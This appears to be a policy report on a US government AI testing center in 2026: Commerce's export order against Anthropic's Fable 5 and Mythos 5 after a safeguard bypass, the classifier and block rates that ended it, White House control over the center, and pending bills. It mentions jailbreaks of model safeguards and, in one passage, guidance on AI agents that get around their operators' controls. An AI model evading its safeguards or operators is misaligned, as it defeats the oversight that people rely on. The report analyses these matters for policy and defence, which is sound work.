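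Pressure to end the shutdown grew quickly. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They argued that Fable 5's ability to find vulnerabilities wasn't unique and that defenders needed such tools. Allied governments also wanted access, but Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Bessent had received Jassy's warning a few days earlier, so he seems to have helped start the restriction as well as end it.

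Herrera and Nolan understood that the first talks had ended by Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

### The partial release of June 26

Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on June 26. Reddie quotes him as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter let organizations on an attached list use the model without a license, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the order on Fable 5. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its new models to trusted partners.

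Commerce released Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, before Fable 5. This makes sense if the "appropriate safeguards" were mainly checks on who the users were. A bank or a power company on an approved list is a smaller risk than an anonymous member of the public, even if it has the more dangerous version. The center can test whether a classifier blocks harmful requests, but that skill does little to help decide whether a company belongs on the list. Intelligence agencies are better placed to judge that.

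### The new safeguard and the end of the order

On June 30 Anthropic announced that the export controls on both models had ended, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

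If 99 percent of attempts were blocked and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic watches for users who keep trying. It also says that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The block rate therefore shows little about the remaining danger unless someone, such as a government tester, also measures what those answers contain.

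According to Anthropic, researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware also reported that the center reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic doesn't give the center's scores, the number of attempts or the dates of the tests, and it had an interest in a favorable summary. But it is unlikely to have invented the claim outright, because it spoke publicly about a government office with which it has a continuing agreement.

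Anthropic also disputed that the bypass was dangerous. It tested older and weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. An export control on Fable 5 can't keep these abilities from China, because Kimi K2.7 already has them.

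These results are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have enabled. The examples were easy vulnerabilities, and help with those doesn't establish whether the model would also have helped with hard ones. Anthropic says it would not have, and that the bypass exposed no skills unique to Mythos. The center had the staff to check this independently, and doing so would have been more useful to Lutnick on June 12 than a general verdict on the safeguards.

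No agreed standard existed for how bad a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. Anthropic proposed one together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

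Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It named the center among the offices it had been working with. The order therefore probably improved the center's access, although developers may now see the center's tests as a way to avoid another letter.

### Kessler's testimony

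In July, Kessler answered questions about the order at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of Defense, Energy and State have a right to review license applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their approval.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Jassy's complaint had prompted the order. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on "our evaluation of the risks". He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. When she pressed him about whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that such analysis was done elsewhere in Commerce and named the center.

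This is the clearest official statement so far that BIS relies on the center for the technical side of an export control. It goes further than the June 2025 promise that the two would coordinate. But Kessler was describing how they divide the work. In the reported exchange, he didn't say that the center had judged Fable 5 too dangerous to export, or that Lutnick had read the center's assessment before signing the letter.

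His answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. If the center had tested the old safeguards by June 12 and found them extraordinarily strong, Commerce restricted the model despite that finding. The center may instead have thought the safeguards were strong but the underlying model so dangerous that even one bypass mattered. Or it may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, to compare them with the new ones. A dated report would show which explanation is right, but in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

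Kessler was probably right about the procedure, at least for is-informed letters in general. By most accounts, though, the Treasury and the White House influenced the order more than BIS did. Without a formal review, no department had to give written reasons, and none could appeal.

Lawmakers objected mainly to the lack of rules. Jayapal criticized the order as ad hoc enforcement, and Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Senator Mark Warner had told CyberScoop in June that restrictions on exporting advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent, risk-based process. Legal analysts had made a similar complaint. Rozenshtein described a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch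 Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes his view that the government has enormous power over such models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

Mayer Brown's lawyers proposed, as a partial remedy, that BIS publish a temporary control that applies to every developer once it knows which technical features concern it. Such a control would need a threshold, such as a score on a hacking test, and the center would be the natural office to set the threshold and test models against it.

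Kessler didn't promise such a rule, though he expected more rules on model releases eventually. He pointed to the President's June 2 executive order, which set up a voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. He said developers now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process. The center's tests remain formally voluntary, but a developer that declines them has to consider what BIS might do.

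### Did the test end the order?

The sequence of events suggests that the center's test gave Commerce grounds to lift the controls. The government objected to a bypass, Anthropic built a classifier against it, the center tested the classifier, and Commerce then lifted the controls. Fall was in the technical talks from the first Monday. Lutnick said in his post on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

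He added that the purpose was "alignment across the US Government" and stronger American leadership in AI. Read literally, the first phrase means getting officials to agree with each other, which fits the other explanation. Under that explanation, the White House wanted to end the dispute because it was hurting American customers, allies and a leading American company, and the test gave the White House a respectable reason to do so. Transformer concluded that the center was only "peripherally involved" and that its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

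Two details suggest that the test does not deserve most of the credit. Commerce had already begun easing its restrictions on June 26 by releasing Mythos 5, which did not depend on Fable 5's new classifier. And if the center thought the old safeguards were also extraordinarily strong, its results do not clearly explain why Commerce restricted Fable 5 on June 12 and released it on June 30. The changes between those dates were that Anthropic closed one gap and made several promises.

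Pressure alone doesn't explain the timing very well either. The cybersecurity executives and allied governments were complaining within days, yet Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks while Anthropic built and tested a fix. Most likely, Bessent, Wiles and others created the will to settle, and the test was a condition of the settlement for Fable 5. In that case, the center could have delayed the model's return by reporting that the classifier failed, but it probably couldn't have forced Commerce to lift the order by reporting that the classifier worked. There is much less evidence that the center's earlier test influenced the decision to impose the order.

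### From models to chips

BIS can send the same kind of letter to a chip company, and did so before its 2022 controls on China. Kessler's account of the procedure applies there too, because he was describing these letters in general. Any useful finding the center has about a Chinese developer needs to reach BIS before officials start drafting a letter, because they may finish it the same day.

The center's technical role carries over less easily to chip exports. The June order covered AI models, which the center tests, so it could attack Fable 5's safeguards and see directly whether they held. Anthropic gave the testers everything they needed because it wanted its two products back. With chips, the center would have to predict what a buyer will build with them, and the buyer has no reason to help. Alibaba, for example, wouldn't open its laboratory to an American government office to get a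 shipment of H200s.

Mistakes are also easier to correct with a hosted model than with an exported chip. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within about five hours of the letter, and it could do so again if somebody found a worse bypass. Commerce could therefore accept some uncertainty when it relied on the center's test. A chip that has reached a data center in China keeps working whatever BIS later decides, so officials need more confidence in the evidence before approving a sale.

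The legal doubts about cloud access mostly don't apply to chips, because a chip is a physical item that crosses a border, but they do apply when a Chinese company rents chips in another country. BIS's rule on remote access avoids them by requiring a license for the chips themselves, so BIS doesn't have to claim that every session on a rented machine is an export. BIS has no equivalent for a model like Fable 5, which can serve customers worldwide from a server in the United States.

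## White House control over the center in 2026

Several officials who shaped the June order on Anthropic's models were also gaining control of the center. By November 2026 the center had lost two directors, and White House officials were deciding much of what it could publish and whom its senior staff reported to. This affects export controls because the case for keeping the center in Commerce depends on the Commerce Secretary directing it.

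### Two directors in a few months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. Transformer also attributes the removal partly to hostility toward the company.

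Neither account mentions a concern that Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. That could have been a better reason for the White House, though few people know how to test the most advanced models without having worked for a company that builds them. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

Chris Fall was director by early May and led technical talks with Anthropic in June. He resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8 that gives no date or reason for his departure. The head of NIST has been acting director since. This formally brings the center closer to Lutnick, but the acting director also has to run the rest of NIST.

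### The May agreements

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the center test their models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave the center versions with reduced or no safeguards.

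Versions without safeguards are especially useful for export questions because testing them shows what the model could do for somebody who had stolen its weights and removed the safeguards, while a test of the normal product shows how often it refuses a dangerous request. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

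Later in May, Reuters found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. The link first led to an error message and then to the center's home page, according to Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal*. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained why. In June, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on model testing.

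That explanation implies a temporary measure, but NIST's list of the center's publications still omitted the announcement in late November, almost six months after President Trump signed the order. Deleting a web page doesn't cancel an agreement, however, and Transformer's sources said in July that the center was still testing advanced models. Microsoft had also published its own account, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

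### The executive order of June 2

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but canceled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Both the May draft and the final order rule that out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

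Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reproduces the order's full text. The order names more than a dozen officials and bodies, but not the center. Its main deadlines fell 30 and 60 days after signing, on July 2 and August 1. In the table, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security, and NSA is the National Security Agency in the Defense Department.

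| Task | Deadline | In charge | To be consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives on defending civilian government networks | July 2 | Homeland Security, through CISA | White House budget office, National Security Adviser, National Cyber Director |
| A clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | July 2 | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| A classified test of models' hacking skills, and a voluntary review framework | August 1 | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, Commerce through NIST |
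| Deciding which models the framework covers | None stated | Director of NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others at Defense |

NIST therefore has a written right to be consulted about the test and the framework, which is more than it has under BIS's licensing rules. But it has no right to be consulted when the NSA director decides whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model". The center could contribute through NIST, or under a clause on coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate".

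The 2023 order selected models by the computing power used to train them. This one selects them by measured hacking skill, which is closer to the actual danger but can be measured only once a model is far enough along to test. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, two of the center's main subjects, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. Under the order, this period ends with the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as ending with the public release. If a company planned to give its partners a model on October 1 and release it to the public on October 20, the government could have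 it from September 1, seven weeks before the public.

The order doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger. It states that its section on models doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. But it leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later Lutnick used one of those powers to restrict Anthropic's models.

Trump's national security memorandum, from the same week, gave the center an even smaller role. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that it called for closer partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard advanced models against foreign adversaries. According to Hindustan Times, the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center.

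The order was a victory for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing. Some of their colleagues complained that it assigned a new group work that the center was already doing. The complaint has some merit, because the center tested unreleased models for hacking skills and chaired the TRAINS taskforce. However, the NSA knows more about how foreign governments break into networks, and it can compare a model's attacks with methods that the center's unclassified tests would have to leave out.

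### GPT-5.6 and the confidential framework

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first test of the new approach, though the framework wasn't finished. According to Transformer, the administration delayed and then approved the model, and the center was only peripherally involved in both decisions. On June 26, OpenAI had limited the first release of its new models to trusted partners at the government's request, which is the sequence the order describes.

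The order does not give anyone the power to approve a release, but OpenAI had good reason to wait because it had just seen how Lutnick's letter affected Anthropic. The episode is therefore better evidence of the officials' informal power than of how the framework works.

As with Anthropic's models, OpenAI's published description of GPT-5.6 lists vulnerabilities that the British AI Security Institute found but none that the center found. Transformer suggests that the British institute has been better at finding them, though the center may have kept its findings private.

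The administration met the August 1 deadline. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

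The White House's framework for testing AI models was still confidential on September 10. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework.

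Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, because a developer could train a model to do well on known questions, and some questions may reveal methods of attack. Secrecy is harder to justify for the procedure, because publishing which office runs the tests, how long a review takes and who can ask a company to wait would give an attacker little help.

The center seems to have a part in the framework. Transformer wrote in July that it would reportedly play a "crucial" role, and Reuters wrote in October that it had a role in testing models before deployment. But outsiders can't tell whether the center runs some of the tests, advises the NSA or only supplies methods.

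### What the center stopped publishing

In the week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The center kept testing models for the government. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluations. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

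In November the Associated Press wrote that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Yet NIST's list of the center's publications, as it stood on November 24, includes four entries newer than the instruction. NIST puts the newest entries first, which helps to date them:

| Publication | When it appeared | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1 | Test of a Chinese model |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17 | Test of a Chinese model |
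| Joint exercise with the British institute, apparently the Kimi K3 test | About July 23 | Test of a Chinese model |
| GLM-5.3 | Between late August and mid-October | Test of a Chinese model |
| Practices for handling AI incidents | October, apparently the 16th | Guidance for developers |

NIST's entry on GLM-5.3 has the least certain date. It mentions the release of the model's weights, so the center can't have posted it before late August. It appears below the October guidance on the list, so it is probably older.

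The center's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 gives detailed results, so the Associated Press claim is too broad if it means all research. The same article describes the missing material more narrowly, as reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, and says that Congress began asking about them in August.

That description fits American models. The new entries include no assessments of American models, although the center tested at least Anthropic's during the summer. The instruction may have covered only American models from the start, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones by mid-July. The GLM-5.2 report came out two weeks before the framework was due, so officials hadn't simply waited for agencies to finish implementing the order.

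Public assessments devoted to American models were already rare. NIST lists two joint tests of models before their release, both from when the center was the AI Safety Institute. The June instruction made the existing focus on Chinese models official policy, at least for a time.

It also left developers to tell the public about the government's tests of their products. Anthropic said the center considered Fable 5's safeguards strong, and Altman said the review of Astra had gone well. Both accounts may be accurate, but companies have little reason to volunteer bad results.

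The October guidance is different because it doesn't assess any particular model. The center wrote it with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies in charge of the June framework. It covers AI agents that get around their operators' controls without being told to. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, which include shutting down the unwanted behavior, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. So the center could still publish general advice, including with security agencies.

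### A new name and new reporting lines

On September 29, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and in documents not fixed by statute, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). No statute defines the center's job, so nothing prevented renaming it, and Reuters was using "CAISSI" by October 12. Because the order applied across the executive branch, this change reveals much less about the center than its 2025 renaming.

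A more important change came in October, when the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. The officials, whom the report didn't name, would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

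The White House and the Commerce Department gave The Information different accounts of the move. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the President's decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes the move look like something Lutnick had agreed to rather than a loss of authority. His invitation would date from around April, when the White House removed Burns.

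By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited by ABC News. The former officials didn't identify the office or say whether the arrangement was a looser version of the October plan. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center.

Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The list includes nobody from Commerce, though it may be incomplete. It is unclear how the force will divide the work with Kratsios and Cairncross, so the center's staff could receive instructions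 from several offices.

### More influence or less independence

People who favor the move expect it to give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support the expectation of more prominence, since Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross had much more influence over the Anthropic order than Fall did. A tester who works for Cairncross can tell him directly that a jailbreak exposes only easy vulnerabilities, while the same finding from a tester at NIST might reach him after he has made up his mind.

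The center needs money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the center's. The two comparisons roughly agree, because Transformer also counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which raises the center's funding to about $15 million a year. White House support could help the center get a larger budget, but Congress would still have to approve it.

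Critics worry that the White House will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such positions. In 2026, White House officials removed a director, had an announcement deleted and stopped some reports. This gives the critics some support, but none of the accounts shows officials changing a test result.

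Pressure could also come from officials who want more weight on security, such as Cairncross and Bessent. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might worry that national security officials would judge their models too risky and slow their release. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could hold back innovation no matter who runs it. A center that answers to the White House might be pushed to play down a danger or exaggerate it, depending on which advisers have more influence at the time.

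OpenAI has lobbied officials to preserve the center's power and wants it to have more resources, partly because the center has working relationships with the leading companies. Those relationships could suffer if the testers report to an official who helped decide to restrict Anthropic's models. A developer might still hand over its model for fear of a letter from Commerce, but volunteer less about the model's weaknesses.

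The British institute is close to political leaders but still publishes many of its results, and developers list the vulnerabilities it finds. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from the country's signals intelligence agency. The American system differs in many ways, but the White House could also give the center's staff access to the President's advisers and still let them publish reports on American models.

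### What remains of sharing a department

The center still belongs to NIST, which employs most of its staff, publishes its reports and provides its acting director. Lutnick keeps his formal authority over all of that. But he may lose control of the three senior officials' time, and with it much of his ability to order the center to help BIS.

White House control may not reduce the center's influence on major export decisions. The White House led on the H200 sales, and officials outside Commerce took over much of the work on the November rule on remote access. Experts working for Kratsios and Cairncross would be closer to such decisions than they were at NIST, and could bypass a Commerce Secretary who opposed a restriction.

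Even then, their findings would have to go back to Commerce to have any legal effect, because BIS issues the licenses and letters. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, says he relies on the center for technical analysis. If the analysts answer to the White House, he would need its cooperation to get their time, as he would with experts from any other agency.

Sharing a department with BIS probably matters most for ordinary license applications, which rarely reach the President's advisers. A licensing officer who wants to know how good a foreign buyer's models are can still call the center. The center's published tests of Chinese models may answer part of the question. Any further help depends on how many experienced testers stay at NIST and whether their new supervisors let them spend time on BIS's questions.

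## Proposals to strengthen the center or move it

No statute establishes the center, so a Commerce Secretary can reorganize or close it without asking Congress. Members of both parties want to change that. Two bills would write the center into law and keep it in NIST, and a longer draft would let the Secretary place it elsewhere in the department. Two other bills would impose binding duties on AI developers and create a new testing office or program outside NIST. None of the five proposals appears to have become law. None appears to give testers a vote on individual chip licenses, though the one from 2024 would have let them set rules for chip sellers.

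### The center's budget

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that the higher figure of about $15 million includes half of the two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. When the loan runs out, the center's spending will fall by a third unless Congress makes up the difference.

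The $20 million budget in the House bill would double the center's appropriation, but because of the loan, it would be only a third more than the center can spend now. The bill would also only authorize Congress to spend the money, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide it.

### Two bills that would keep the center in NIST

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on June 18. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, the latest action listed in *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill tracker from the science policy news service FYI. The bill would change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

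The text dated June 16, two days before the introduction, covers most of what the center already does. The center would sign voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified evaluations, and test American models and those of foreign adversaries. It would also compare the two sides' progress toward "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones", so it would be legally required to measure something like the capability lag. The director would have no regulatory or enforcement power.

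The bill would help the center most with decisions made at the White House. The President's staff would have to include the center's director in any interagency process they convened on AI policy, and the director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This requirement would arguably have applied to the talks that led to the June order on Anthropic's models. It would not cover ordinary license reviews, because BIS runs them.

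Another provision could make the center less useful to BIS. It would bar any government from using information that a developer gave the center to regulate that developer's related activities. Suppose Anthropic gives the center a new model, and testers find that the model can hack into power companies. If BIS then restricts exports of the model, Anthropic could argue that BIS is using protected information. It is unclear whether the center's own test results count as information "shared with or provided to" the director.

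This problem wouldn't arise with a Chinese open-weight model, because the center can download it without the developer's help. Under the bill, the center could speak freely to BIS about DeepSeek but might have to be careful about what it said about Anthropic.

The director could publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This would give a director some legal support for resisting an instruction to stop publishing assessments, like the one in June. But it would not require publication, and the Commerce Secretary would choose the director.

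The bill's sponsors and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, agree that $20 million is, or may be, too little. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that prevents bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which is $20 million for the center.

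Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill would let the Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service pay rules, and the amendment would have removed that limit.

Under the June 16 text of the bill, the Secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST, which is weaker than Transformer's description that the bill "calls for" a study. The study would cover only a move to another agency in Commerce or to a new Commerce agency of its own. BIS, the licensing bureau, is part of Commerce, so the study could consider merging the center with it, though the text doesn't suggest this.

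The other bill that would keep the center in NIST is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in February with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper. Its main purpose is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI. The center would get 17 functions, ranging from testing methods to a list of occupations for which workers need AI training. The functions would again include watermarking, which Lutnick left off his list in 2025. The section on the center doesn't authorize a specific amount of money.

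The Senate bill would separate the center from BIS more strictly than the House bill. Only the center and the company that provided confidential material could see it. Other agencies could get aggregated information with the companies' identities removed, which is of little use to a licensing officer deciding a single application. The center would examine weaknesses in the semiconductor supply chain but would have no part in deciding who may buy chips. In the bill's main provisions on AI standards, export controls appear only as a requirement that foreign partners have their own controls to join a US-led coalition.

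The Senate bill has made less progress than the House bill. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists the bill's last action as an order for a corrected reprint on March 19. A committee approved an earlier version on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), but that version never became law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

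### A larger center that licenses auditors

Obernolte's more ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it as a discussion draft on June 4 and wanted comments before introducing it, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

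The draft authorizes $100 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The center could also charge fees, capped at the cost of its work, to the largest developers and to the auditors it licenses, and spend the money without a further appropriation. The fees would make the center less dependent on Congress, but it would then rely more on money from the industry it examines.

Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would establish the center and appoint its director. Transformer interprets this as a move out of NIST but not out of Commerce. The text doesn't mention NIST as the center's home, but it doesn't require a move either, so the Secretary could leave the center where it is.

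The center's main new power would be to license private auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. Each large developer would write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor to check whether the plan was adequate and the company followed it. The auditor would report to the center, as Cybersecurity Dive explains. The center would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules and could suspend an auditor that broke them. But developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer.

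The draft covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the Biden administration's order and in BIS's 2024 reporting proposal. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must also have annual revenue of more than $50 million to be covered, and more than $500 million to count as large. The law would fix the computing threshold, so the center couldn't change it even if tests showed that models trained with less computation had become dangerous.

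That could happen soon. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, neither GPT-5 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the threshold in its original training.

Under the draft, the center would receive developers' reports, which BIS had proposed in 2024 to collect itself. A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, a failure of its safeguards or a loss of control over it. Large developers could also report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

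The 15-day limit would be too long for some decisions. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 the day after Amazon's chief executive raised the bypass with the White House, so under that limit a report on the bypass could have reached the center two weeks after the order.

The draft would also let the center refer matters from an audit to other agencies "with relevant regulatory jurisdiction" and recommend regulatory action to them and to the President. It doesn't name BIS, but if an auditor found that a developer had left a powerful model's weights poorly protected against foreign theft, the center could send that finding to BIS, which wouldn't have to respond.

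This route would be more useful for controls on American models than for chip licenses, because the auditors would examine developers covered by American law, while a licensing officer usually needs information about a buyer abroad. The draft also contains the House bill's ban on using developers' information to regulate them. That ban fits poorly with a system of referrals, and a developer's lawyer would probably cite it to object to one.

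The draft is unlikely to pass in this Congress. It would override many state AI laws, and Transformer reports that most Democrats found that provision too broad. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers expected opposition from companies and members of Congress to stop the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Lawmakers could return to the section on auditors after the November elections, according to Transformer.

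### Mandatory testing in two other bills

A group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a much stronger office in December 2024. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), Commerce would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to review models before release. An under secretary, equal in rank to the heads of BIS and NIST, would have led it. The bill expired with that Congress about two weeks later, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct.

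This bill is the only one of the five that would have made the testers responsible for part of the chip trade. The office would have written binding rules on customer checks for companies that sell advanced chips, or rent out computing power, to foreigners. Sellers would have had to record each customer's name, its ultimate owner, and where the chips would be used, and to identify and report sales that might threaten national security. The bill defined the chips by BIS's export control classification numbers. Large data centers would also have reported to the office.

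BIS would presumably have kept license decisions, since the bill did not list them among the office's functions. But the bill required the office to work with a group of agencies that included BIS, and each would have sent it at least one employee for a year or more. An export-control official would thus have worked alongside the testers every day, a firmer connection than Lutnick's 2025 promise that the center and BIS would coordinate.

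The bill also linked tests to computing thresholds. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes, based on what models could do in chemistry, biology, nuclear technology and hacking. The new office would have been the obvious source of evidence for those recommendations, but Congress would have decided whether to adopt them.

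In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed giving the job of testing AI models to the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers to take part in a testing program and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* showed the bill still in committee, with no action listed after the day the senators introduced it.

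The bill requires developers to participate in testing, but a company that gave the department everything it asked for could release its model even if the tests went badly. The results would go into a formal report for the developer and a plan for Congress.

That plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The testers would help design this oversight, but Congress would need to pass another law before they could run it. The Energy Secretary could also propose replacing the 10^26 threshold, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The bill doesn't mention chip licenses.

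### Who would gain a say over chips

| Proposal | Latest known status | Home of the testers | Role in chip licenses | Role in compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by House committee, June 2026 | NIST | None | None for chips; defines which AI systems count as "frontier" |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, not introduced | Commerce | None in its section on the center; can refer audit findings to other agencies | None; the law would fix 10^26 |
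| Future of AI Innovation Act | Reprint ordered, March 2026 | NIST | None | None |
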